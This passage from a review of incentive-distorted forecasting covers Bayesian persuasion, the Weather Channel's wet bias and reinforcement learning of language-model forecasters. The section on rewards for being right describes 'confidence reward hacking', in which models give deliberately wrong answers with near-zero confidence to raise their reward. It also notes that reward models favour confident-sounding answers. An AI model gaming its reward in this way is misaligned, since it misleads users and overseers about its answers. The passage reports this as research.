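| 0.6 | 0.3 and above | 45% | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 and above | 65% | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 and above | 75% | 8.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 and above | 85% | 7.5 |

With the bar at 0.9, the fund makes the same decisions as if it could observe each applicant's true belief. But the forecasts are miscalibrated, because applicants whose true belief is between 0.6 and 0.9 all report 0.9, and their projects succeed only 75 percent of the time. A reader who knows about the bar can treat 0.9 as 0.75, but can't tell a project with a 61 percent chance from one with an 89 percent chance.

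A charge of 0.09 for each approval, like Boutilier's deduction, would let the fund lower the bar to 0.6 and receive honest reports. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this would not improve the decisions. If nobody else uses the reports, the fund has no reason to seek honest ones. Honesty matters if, for example, a doctor reads the number as a patient's risk, an insurer uses it to set a premium, or an analyst averages it with other forecasts that applicants have inflated in the same way.

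To try to avoid the distortion, the fund could make approval depend gradually on the report, for example by approving each project with a probability equal to its reported chance of success. Applicants would then add 0.045 to their true probability, except near the top of the scale, and a reader could recover the truth by subtracting 0.045. But a project with a 30 percent chance of success would be approved about a third of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule of this kind can be optimal. A gradual rule has to be steep to sort applicants correctly. In this example, the probability of approval could rise in a straight line from 0 for a report of 0.75 to 1 for a report of 0.9, but it couldn't rise any more slowly just below the bar.

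The result depends on several conditions:

- The fund must announce the rule in advance and keep to it.
- It must know how much applicants value approval compared with accuracy. If approval were worth 0.16 instead of 0.09, they would stretch by 0.4, and a bar of 0.9 would let in everyone above 0.5. The fund does not need to know how many good and bad applicants there are.
- It must know which score applies. With the logarithmic score and the same prize of 0.09, the right bar would be about 0.79.
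- Approval must not be too valuable. An applicant at the break-even probability loses 0.4² = 0.16 by claiming certainty, so if approval is worth more than that, no bar can keep out everyone below 0.6. If it were worth 0.25, the fund could approve a random 64 percent of those who claim certainty. That would bring the value of applying back down to 0.16 and deter the weak applicants, but the fund would also turn away 36 percent of the good projects.

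The model also describes a single application with a yes-or-no outcome, and it scores every report, including reports on rejected projects. A fund that never learns how a rejected project would have turned out can't score those reports, so it faces the problem of untested actions from the previous section.

### Messages that cost nothing

Without an accuracy score, the adviser on commission would recommend protection every night, so the grower would learn nothing from the advice. Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to verify *cheap talk*. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still convey some information if the two sides want similar things.

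Suppose a council wants to set its spending on flood defences, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match the risk. An engineer knows the risk, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but wants the council to spend 0.1 more than that. If the council took exact figures at face value, the engineer would overstate the risk by 0.1. If the council expected this and subtracted 0.1, the engineer would overstate the risk by more.

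A coarser message can still be credible. Suppose the engineer says "low" for risks below 0.3 and "high" for risks above it. The council then spends 0.15 or 0.65, the average risk in each range. When the risk is 0.3, the engineer wants spending of 0.4, which is halfway between the two levels, and so is indifferent between the messages. The engineer prefers to say "low" at any lower risk and "high" at any higher risk. But if the engineer wanted the council to spend 0.25 or more above the risk, no message would be informative.

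### Persuasion with calibrated forecasts

A client who can't score each forecast might at least keep records and check calibration, which would catch an adviser who said 0.2 every night in a valley where frost comes on one night in ten. But a forecaster with a stake in the client's decision can still influence it a great deal with perfectly calibrated forecasts. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow developed the standard theory of this kind of influence in 2011, under the name *Bayesian persuasion*.

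Their best-known example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses in advance how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The probability of guilt is then exactly 0.5 after an incriminating result and 0 after any other.

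The judge convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent. A fully revealing investigation would lead to 30 convictions, and no investigation would lead to none. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as by acquitting everyone, so the investigation is worth nothing to a judge who considers both kinds of error equally bad.

The frost adviser can do the same. Suppose the adviser knows as much as the informed forecaster from the first section. To sell more protection, the adviser can group about 23 of the 80 safe nights with the 20 risky ones and forecast 0.2 for all of them.

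| Forecaster | Forecasts over 100 nights | Calibrated | Nights of protection | Grower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.1 on all 100 | Yes | 0 | 1,000 |
| Honest, informed | 0.4 on 20, 0.025 on 80 | Yes | 20 | 600 |
| Slanted, informed | 0.2 on 43, 0.025 on 57 | Yes | 43 | 1,000 |

The slanted forecasts more than double the adviser's commissions and make the information worthless to the grower. No calibration check would reveal this, no matter how long the record is.

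The prosecutor must be bound to report the investigation's results. Otherwise the prosecutor would always report "guilty" and the judge would ignore the report. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show that a calibration test can replace that commitment. In their model, an expert makes a forecast in every period and the client compares all past forecasts with the outcomes. While the record looks calibrated, the client takes each forecast at face value. If the record stops looking calibrated, the client stops following the forecasts and the expert incurs a penalty until the record recovers.

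An expert who knows the true probabilities can always pass a calibration test by forecasting honestly, but Jain and Perchet prove that the expert's highest possible long-run payoff is the one from Bayesian persuasion. The expert can merge honest forecasts into vaguer ones and still pass, as long as the averages stay right, but can't make them more extreme. In the paper's example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, so the honest forecast of rain is 80 percent after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. The expert could say 60 percent on two-thirds of the 80 percent days and one-third of the 20 percent days, and 40 percent on the rest. Over ten days of sample data, both the honest forecasts and the vaguer ones pass the test, while forecasts of 100 and 0 percent fail.

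The theorem assumes that whatever the expert is forecasting, such as the weather, follows a stable random process. The penalty for failing the test must be large compared with anything the expert could gain from the client's actions, and the client must tighten the test slowly enough for honest forecasters to pass. Yingni Guo and Eran Shmaya found a related result in 2021 for a single forecast, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the truth.

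Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that an expert who knows nothing about the process can also learn to pass a calibration test. Jain and Perchet find that an informed expert can guarantee a higher payoff than an uninformed one, so knowledge is valuable in this setting partly because it lets the expert gain more by slanting forecasts.

Calibration does give the client some protection. Jain and Perchet prove that a client who best-responds to calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as with any fixed action. The grower's cost of 1,000 just meets this guarantee, since never protecting also costs 1,000. A client who ignores forecasters' records and gradually shifts towards the actions that have worked best does no better against a strategic expert, and sometimes gives the expert more.

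A strictly proper score penalizes withholding information. The slant raises the Brier score from 0.0675 to 0.0825. If the adviser's pay were reduced by 100 times the Brier score, slanting would lose the adviser 1.5 a night in accuracy pay and gain only about 0.23 in extra commissions.

### Rain forecasts at the Weather Channel

The best-known case of slanted forecasting by people is the "wet bias" of commercial weather forecasts. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected 169,163 forecasts from the website of the Weather Channel, an American television network, over 14 months from November 2004. For each of 42 places across the United States, they compared the stated chance of rain during the day with hourly records from a nearby weather station.

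The site gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and rain followed only 5.5 percent of the time. Someone who could pay 10 to prevent a loss of 100 would have acted on those forecasts, spending 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5.5. Same-day forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were well calibrated. The overall bias was larger from April to September, when the average same-day forecast was 26 percent and rain fell 18 percent of the time.

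Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, gave a motive for biased rain forecasts when he said that with unbiased ones "we'd probably be in trouble". *tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) quotes the remark in a passage by the forecaster Nate Silver, who explains that viewers don't mind an unexpectedly fine day but blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic.

The data fit that motive less well than they seem to. Suppose viewers' blame works like the Brier penalty but counts w times as much when it rains. The forecaster then minimizes expected blame by reporting w times the true odds of rain. For a true 5.5 percent chance to be reported as 20 percent, w must be about 4.3. But the same w would turn a true 50 percent into 81 percent, and the Weather Channel's forecasts in that range were accurate.

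Bickel and Kim, with Rose's help, worked out another possible explanation. The company's meteorologists changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves. Software then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that fit the new description. Any chance of rain up to 29 percent counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all those probabilities as nearly equivalent. This would explain why the errors were concentrated at the low end, without assuming that anyone intended them.

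The method of comparison may have added to the same-day gap. The researchers recorded forecasts in the late morning, US Central time, and counted only rain that fell after the forecast. If the website's figure still covered the whole day from 7 a.m., it would have looked too high. This can't fully explain the gap, because forecasts of 0 to 20 percent made a day ahead were miscalibrated in the same way.

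A larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), found much less bias in 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. Some of the forecasts came from the government's National Weather Service. The table shows averages for forecasts made one day ahead.

| | Average forecast | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
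| Weather Channel, 2004–2006 | 24.5% | 21.2% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–2010, October to March | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–2010, April to September | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–2010, October to March | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–2010, April to September | 18.9% | 22.0% |

The Weather Channel's forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too dry on average. The National Weather Service's were too, but partly because its website left out most chances below 20 percent and the researchers counted the blanks as zeros.

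The clearest evidence of deliberate slanting in these studies is that The Weather Channel avoided forecasts of 50 percent because it believed people would take them to mean that the forecaster didn't know. According to the passage in Sharp, it rounded them to 40 or 60. In the 2009 and 2010 warm seasons, the site's most common forecast for eight days ahead was a 60 percent chance of rain, although it rained on only about 22 percent of days. Bickel and colleagues point out that 50 percent would have been a strong statement, because it was more than twice the usual chance of rain.

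Not every forecaster with an audience develops a wet bias. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) covers 14 months of forecasts in Oklahoma City. Only two of the media outlets gave numerical chances of rain, and both gave chances that were too low. It rained on about 12 percent of the occasions when they forecast a 0 percent chance. When one outlet forecast seven days ahead, it rained slightly more often after forecasts of 0 percent than after forecasts of 20 percent.

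### Reputation and timing

Economists who forecast growth or recessions seldom earn a commission on anyone's decision, but they do benefit from a good reputation. Suppose ten economists all believe that the chance of a recession is 0.3, and the press will celebrate only the most accurate. If the other nine say 0.3, an economist who also says 0.3 can expect a tenth of the credit. Saying 0.29 instead gives a 70 percent chance of winning outright, because 0.29 is the most accurate forecast if no recession occurs. A prize for coming first therefore rewards economists for differing from the others, even under a scoring rule that would reward honesty if each economist were paid separately.

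David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum tested a related theory in 1999 on two decades of US growth forecasts. The forecasters whose pay depended most on publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. But firms that depend on publicity may also use more unusual models, which would produce the same pattern without any misreporting. Some forecasters have the opposite incentive because they mainly fear having the worst prediction, so they may stay close to the consensus despite private information that it is wrong.

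Public attention can also distort forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) discusses the "forecaster's dilemma", in which the public checks old forecasts only after an extreme event such as the 2008 financial crisis. An economist who predicts disaster every year then looks better than a skilled one, because nobody checks the forecasts for uneventful years.

Hoga and Lehmann find a similar distortion in the timing of rewards. Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and pay out as soon as it does. Forecasters who would rather have their reward sooner care more about being right if the event comes early. Let p be the probability of the event, e the probability that it happens early, and suppose an early reward is worth 1 + d times a late one. The best report under the Brier score is then

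(p + ed) / (1 + ed).

In the paper's example, Alice has won the first match of a best-of-three series against Bob. If each remaining match is a toss-up, she has a 0.75 chance of winning the series and a 0.5 chance of winning it in the next match. With d = 0.1, the best report is 0.76 instead of 0.75, and with d = 0.5 it is 0.8. A question about whether Bob will win has the opposite bias, because the series can end early only if he loses.

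A forecaster who sincerely expected events too soon would make similar errors, but Hoga and Lehmann find strong evidence in data from the forecasting site Metaculus that forecasts respond to the incentive. They conclude that published forecasts of events without a fixed date, such as wars and technological breakthroughs, probably overstate the chance that the event will come early.

### Warnings for people who under-react

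Some forecasters slant their forecasts to benefit the audience, like the one who exaggerated the risk of frost to a distrustful grower. This motive is hard to distinguish from self-protection using the numbers alone. A broadcaster who believed viewers ignored a 5 percent chance of rain might inflate only the low forecasts. That would match the Weather Channel's errors better than a constant fear of blame does. But the studies recorded only forecasts and rainfall. Without data on what viewers did or what the forecasters believed about them, the studies can't show whether anyone had this motive.

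Inflating forecasts also stops working once the audience learns about it. Suppose people halve any probability they hear, and a forecaster doubles every risk to compensate. After a few seasons, people notice that the event happens half as often as forecast, and they discount the forecasts further. The forecaster then has to exaggerate more to get the same response, as the engineer would with the flood council.

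Uneven inflation is even harder to correct. Someone who learned from the Weather Channel's record that "20 percent" meant about 5 percent might reasonably divide every forecast by four. They would then read "60 percent" as 15 percent and leave their umbrella at home, even though the site's same-day forecasts of 60 percent were about right. A forecaster who worries that people will under-react can avoid this by reporting the probability unchanged and adding advice, such as to cover plants if the chance of frost is above 20 percent.

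## Language models trained to forecast

Training with rewards shifts a language model's forecasts towards whatever is rewarded, much as a commission can tempt a human adviser to slant a forecast. Most published experiments reward accuracy with a proper score. A few give more weight to particular decisions or reward the decision itself.

### The training loop

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. Each training example is a yes-or-no question about the news, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model receives summaries of articles published up to a cutoff date (3 December 2025 for this question), writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. It does this eight times per question. Articles published after the cutoff establish the outcome, and a scoring rule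 turns each forecast into a reward. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for the question from each reward, then adjusts the model's parameters to make reasoning that earned an above-average reward more likely and reasoning that earned a below-average reward less likely. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from examples to copy.

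Suppose a model makes four forecasts of frost for a night when the true risk is 0.25, and the reward is minus the Brier penalty. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is above or below the group's average.

| Forecast | If frost comes | If it does not | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.335 | +0.165 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.165 | +0.135 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | +0.115 | +0.015 | +0.04 |
| 0.7 | +0.385 | −0.315 | −0.14 |

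After any single night, the forecast that was most extreme in the right direction gets the biggest boost. The forecast of 0.2, which is closest to the true probability, gets the biggest total boost only over many similar nights.

This can fail under *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the popular method that introduced these group comparisons, because it also divides the results by the spread of rewards within the group. In the example, the spread is 0.27 after a frost and 0.19 otherwise, so the division shrinks the updates from frosty nights more. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large groups this trains the model towards a different probability, found by dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread for that outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The target for frost becomes 0.19 instead of 0.25, and a grower who relied on it would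 leave the crop unprotected.

The distortion shows up in practice. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market. With standard GRPO, 39 percent of the model's forecasts were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 8 percent were that extreme, although some of the model's reasoning turned into gibberish. Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores, mostly through miscalibration, while the model's top choice was right about as often as before.

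### Rewards for being right

Most training for reasoning uses a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over many attempts, this reward works like the linear score, which pushes every probability to 0 or 1. Training therefore favours giving the more likely answer every time, so how often the model gives each answer no longer reflects its uncertainty. If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward.

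*SanSi* (2026) fixes the first problem by subtracting the probability the model gave its answer from the reward. An option then gains probability only while it is right more often than the model chooses it, and on average the training optimizes the Brier score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, address the second problem. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

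1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and
−q² if it is wrong.

The reward is the usual one for correctness minus a Brier penalty for the stated confidence. The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed.

| | Correct answers | Calibration error | Correct, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
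|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the subject it was trained on, the correctness-only model was wrong 37 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had claimed certainty in every answer. It was still better calibrated than the untrained model, but only because it was right more often. On other subjects, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse. A separate model trained to estimate how often the correctness-only model was right reduced the error to 0.07 on the original subject and 0.24 on the others. Much of the miscalibration can therefore be corrected after training, but this requires running a second model.

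*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also finds that rewarding correctness makes models extremely overconfident. It suggests that this happens because the reasoning has already settled the decision by the time the model writes it down, so the probability of the decision word doesn't indicate how uncertain the case was. Adjusting those probabilities directly during training cut the calibration error by up to 9 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

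The accuracy term needs care because a model that chooses its own answer also chooses what its confidence refers to. It could choose an answer because its correctness is easy to predict, just as the expert recommended frost protection because a protected crop is easy to predict. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, Damani and colleagues' reward averages p², so the answer most likely to be right also earns the most. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier term, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with confidence near zero would earn almost 0. The model would then earn more by answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 percent chance of being right.

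*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking* and shows that models do it selectively on real question sets. Doubling the weight of the Brier term is enough to create the incentive for any answer with less than an even chance of being correct. The problem does not arise when a model forecasts a fixed yes-or-no question, because the model cannot change which event its probability refers to.

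### Five proper scores

Turtel and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing what happens when developers reward a model for serving particular users. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 news questions, using a different strictly proper score for each, and tested every version on 965 other questions. The questions covered events in politics, business, science and sport that were 7 to 90 days away. Two of the scores, from the beta family, concentrate weight around a chosen decision threshold. Beta(2,8) centres the weight on 0.2, the grower's threshold, and Beta(8,8) on 0.5.

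The table gives the results as penalties, so lower is better in every column.

| Trained on | Brier | Calibration error | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.0993 | 0.1093 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.0996 | 0.1078 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.1017 | 0.1094 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.1003 | 0.1107 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.1093 | 0.1113 |
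| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.1067 | 0.1297 |

The spherical score is another standard strictly proper rule. All five versions had better Brier scores than the untrained model. But the model trained on Beta(8,8) remained almost as miscalibrated as the untrained model, and was the worst of the five even on Beta(8,8). On Beta(2,8), which represents users like the grower, it did worse than the untrained model. Both results held whether the researchers scored one forecast per question, the median of five, or all five separately.

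Of these scores, Beta(8,8) is the closest to a real decision payoff. About 90 percent of its weight lies on thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so the incentive to find the true probability is much stronger in that range than near 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes 0.45 and reports 0.6 loses about 60 times as much as one who believes 0.05 and reports 0.2, although the Brier score treats the two errors as equal. Only 28.5 percent of the test events happened, so many of the correct probabilities must have been low, where the reward barely differs between forecasts. That would explain the poor calibration, and it might also explain the poor result on the model's own score if the reward gave the model too little to learn from in 200 steps.

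The model trained on the grower's score, Beta(2,8), did much better, but the score's focus gave it no clear advantage. When judged by Beta(2,8), it did slightly worse than the models trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores. It did better than both when the researchers scored a single forecast per question.

Such small differences mean little, because the main comparison has only one training run per score. Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each. The calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 for the logarithmic score and from 0.059 to 0.073 for Brier, and the logarithmic version had the better average Brier score. The gap between Beta(8,8) and the other scores is larger than this variation, but nobody has repeated the Beta(8,8) run.

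Other factors could also have contributed. All versions used the same learning rate and other settings, which may have suited some scores better than others. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about 2,700 tokens (pieces of words) per forecast, while the spherical model wrote about 360, so the versions used different amounts of computation. Beta(8,8) also still rewards a little precision at every probability, so the experiment does not show what training on an actual decision payoff would do.

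Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each improvement into less bias, less noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and more information. The repeated runs did support one distinction, that the logarithmic versions had less bias and noise while the Brier versions had more information. Taking the median of several forecasts removes some of the noise, and in the main comparison it helped the Brier-trained model more.

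Tan and colleagues show that the choice of thresholds can also bias a model's confidence in a predictable direction. One of their rewards weights each threshold c in proportion to 1/(1 + 4c), which favours low thresholds. Under this reward, when the true probability is 0.5, reporting 0.3 loses about 1.4 times as much as reporting 0.7. In their experiments, rewards of this kind tended to make models more overconfident than rewards that favoured high thresholds did. Both kinds are strictly proper, so a perfectly trained model would show no such bias under either.

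### Learning from single outcomes

A news event happens only once, so the training data never include the true probability the model should have given. If that probability is 0.25, a single outcome recorded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.43 around it, compared with 0.043 for the frequency in 100 similar cases.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that this noise can ruin training. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding it according to who won failed because a single result was too noisy a target and the training corrupted the model's reasoning. They then replaced the result with the share of past games won from similar positions, and excluded the reasoning from the training updates. The model became as well calibrated as the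 betting market but was no more accurate than a simple table of past results, so the experiment is better evidence for this way of repairing the training than for using a language model on this task.

Models that forecast news events have learned from single outcomes, so noise alone does not rule out such training. But many news events have no near-identical past cases to average over to reduce the noise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses prices from busy prediction markets as the training target and reports better learning than with final outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as exchanging variance for bias. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but a model trained on them also learns the traders' mistakes.

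If 1 percent of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, the best forecast for an impossible event is 0.01, because it will be recorded as happening that often. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a few such errors can dominate an average logarithmic score when many events are nearly certain.

Ye and colleagues had their model, AlphaBet, forecast the same event on several dates, so that each outcome could be used to score several forecasts. On each date, the model searches an archive of news published up to then, reads articles and gives a probability for every possible answer. It learns from the Brier score, not from betting profits. On 230 events from March to May 2026, training reduced the Brier score, calculated as the sum of the squared errors for all the answers, from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on one date per event reduced it only to 0.668. The crowd's forecasts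 still had a better logarithmic score than AlphaBet's.

The reward covered the search as well as the final probability, so Ye and colleagues checked how much each had improved. They gave the articles collected by the trained and untrained models to several other models and compared the resulting forecasts. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Giving the same articles to the trained model instead of the untrained one improved the score by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from the model getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

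A forecaster with access to market prices could get a good score by copying them. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) hides the prices during training, so the model can improve its Brier score only by doing research or drawing on what it already knows.

### Profit as a test

Developers often report how much money a forecaster would have made by betting. In most of these studies, they trained the model on an accuracy score and used profit only to test it afterwards.

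In a 2025 paper, Turtel and colleagues trained language models on the Brier score and then simulated bets on 1,265 Polymarket questions. If the forecast was above the market price, the simulation bought one share that would pay $1 if the event happened. If it was below, the simulation bet against the event. Each bet cost an extra cent for fees. In the latest version of the paper, from December 2025, the best-calibrated model made $54 on $428 staked, and a combination of seven forecasts made $52 on $433. OpenAI's o1, a leading model when they began, made $39.

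The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, much worse than the market's 0.151. They could still make money because the choice of a one-share bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. If the true probability is 0.6 and the price is 0.5, a forecast of 0.8 is further from the truth than the price, but it leads to a bet that earns 0.10 on average before fees. A forecast of 0.51 or 0.99 would lead to the same bet, so the profit reflects only how often, and on which questions, the forecast was on the right side of the price.

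Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 percent, where the return was about 20 percent. When the market price was far from 50 percent, the model's bets against the market did no better than chance. The simulation assumed that bets would not move the price, which is reasonable for a bet of one share but not for large bets.

When forecasters choose how much to bet, their profit depends on their stakes as well as their forecasts. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) let four models bet on the tournament's 104 matches. The models mostly backed the same teams, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18.1 percent to a gain of 10.3 percent, mainly because they differed in how much they staked and how much they considered the odds. The model with the lowest calibration error on its top picks had the worst Brier score.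 Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned more money than any of the four models did. One tournament is a small sample, so luck probably explains part of the difference in returns.

Other comparisons also separate accuracy from profit. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), the group of models with better calibration and Brier scores was less profitable. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replays a trading system's past decisions with the same probabilities and prices but different rules for choosing and sizing bets, so any difference in profit must come from the rules. Xu and colleagues conclude that returns measure decisions and cannot replace a proper score.

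### Profit and other payoffs as rewards

How well profit would work as a training reward depends on the betting rules. Profit from one-share bets would not reward precise probabilities. *KellyBench* (2026) describes a better rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. Under this rule, a bettor divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to each outcome's probability, which maximizes the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth.

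Suppose the price of a bet on frost is m, and a bettor who reports r stakes a share r of their money on frost and the rest against it. Ignoring fees, their wealth is multiplied by r/m if frost comes and by (1 − r)/(1 − m) if it does not. The logarithm of this multiplier is the bettor's logarithmic score minus the market's, so rewarding the logarithm is strictly proper, but rewarding the money itself is not. At a price of 0.20 and a true risk of 0.25, a dollar bet on frost returns 1.25 on average and a dollar bet against it returns 0.94. A model rewarded for average profit would learn to report certainty and stake everything on frost, as it would under the linear score.

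Some developers reward language models for market results. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a language model to choose one of five recommendations for a stock, from a strong sell to a strong buy. The reward depends on how far the stock then beats or trails the market. Correct recommendations receive a larger reward for larger moves, minus a trading cost, and recommendations in the wrong direction receive an extra penalty. This part of the reward scores only the recommendation, so it can make recommendations more profitable without producing a probability whose calibration a user could check.

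*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a different use of profit, in which a second model trades against the forecaster at the forecaster's own probabilities. If the forecaster gives frost a probability of 0.3 and no frost 0.8, the trader can sell it a bet on each outcome for a total of 1.10. Only one bet pays out, and it pays 1, so the trader is guaranteed a profit of 0.10. The forecaster's training penalty grows with these guaranteed profits. This discourages contradictions, but a forecaster that always gave frost 0.9 and no frost 0.1 would escape the penalty however rarely frost came. The proposal therefore adds a proper score on questions with known answers.

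The most direct experiments with decision payoffs concern whether to answer a question at all. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a threshold τ to set the rewards. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above τ.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on a version of this payoff. They told the model a different threshold t for each maths problem and gave it 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The model's behaviour hardly changed with the threshold. It abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where mistakes carry no penalty, and was overconfident at a threshold of 1. The size of the penalties may have contributed, since the penalty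 for a mistake is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 but 99 at 0.99.

They had more success by removing the threshold from the question. The model gave an answer and a confidence, and its reward was the average payoff over users with every possible threshold. Each user would accept the answer only if the confidence met their threshold. This average equals the reward that Damani and colleagues had built from correctness and the Brier score. A user can apply any threshold to the stated confidence without retraining the model.

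*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews earlier attempts, including one by Mohamadi and colleagues in 2025 that partly succeeded. When they told a single model the penalty for mistakes, it responded only weakly. But at high penalties, training a separate model for each penalty worked better than applying an outside threshold to a model's confidence. This result resembles the case for decision-focused learning. The review also describes a system that learned to abstain every time.

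### Rewards through a reader

Forecasts often reach people inside longer text, such as a report that calls an event likely in one paragraph and lists obstacles in the next. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band, Xuechen Li and colleagues proposed a way to reward such text. Their model writes a paragraph that can include statements such as "I am about 70 percent sure". A second language model plays the reader and uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The writer's reward is based on the logarithmic score of the reader's forecast.

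The writing model is therefore rewarded for including relevant facts and expressing the right amount of doubt about them. Text from models trained this way led to better-calibrated forecasts than text from models trained for factual accuracy, and to about as many correct answers. The logarithmic score represents a wide range of users, so the method rewards usefulness without being tied to one decision. But the writing model learns to suit the reader it trains with, so it would learn to exaggerate if that reader under-reacted to warnings.

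Some later methods score the confidence statements without a reader. Tan and colleagues describe one by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that attaches a confidence to each sentence and gives that confidence a logarithmic score based on whether the sentence is true. Wu and colleagues train a model to mark doubtful steps in a solution, and the only training signal is whether the final answer is right. Both methods make individual claims easier to check, but neither rewards choosing the facts that a reader needs.

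Many chatbots also learn from people who only have to say which of two answers they prefer. Developers usually train a *reward model* to predict these preferences and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Jixuan Leng and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers stated with high confidence, whether or not the answers are good. This training therefore rewards chatbots for sounding certain, and the Weather Channel had a similar incentive when it avoided forecasts of 50 percent.

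Training for approval may also make forecasters more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that training on preferred answers makes different models' errors more similar, which weakens the simulated markets they trade in. The correlation between errors was as high as 0.68, and 0.40 across different families of models. By a standard formula from survey sampling, ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.68 are about as informative as 1.4 independent ones. The measurements come from a test of common misconceptions rather than forecasts of future events, and the models may have learned some of the same mistakes before preference training.

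## Calibration measured by its effect on decisions

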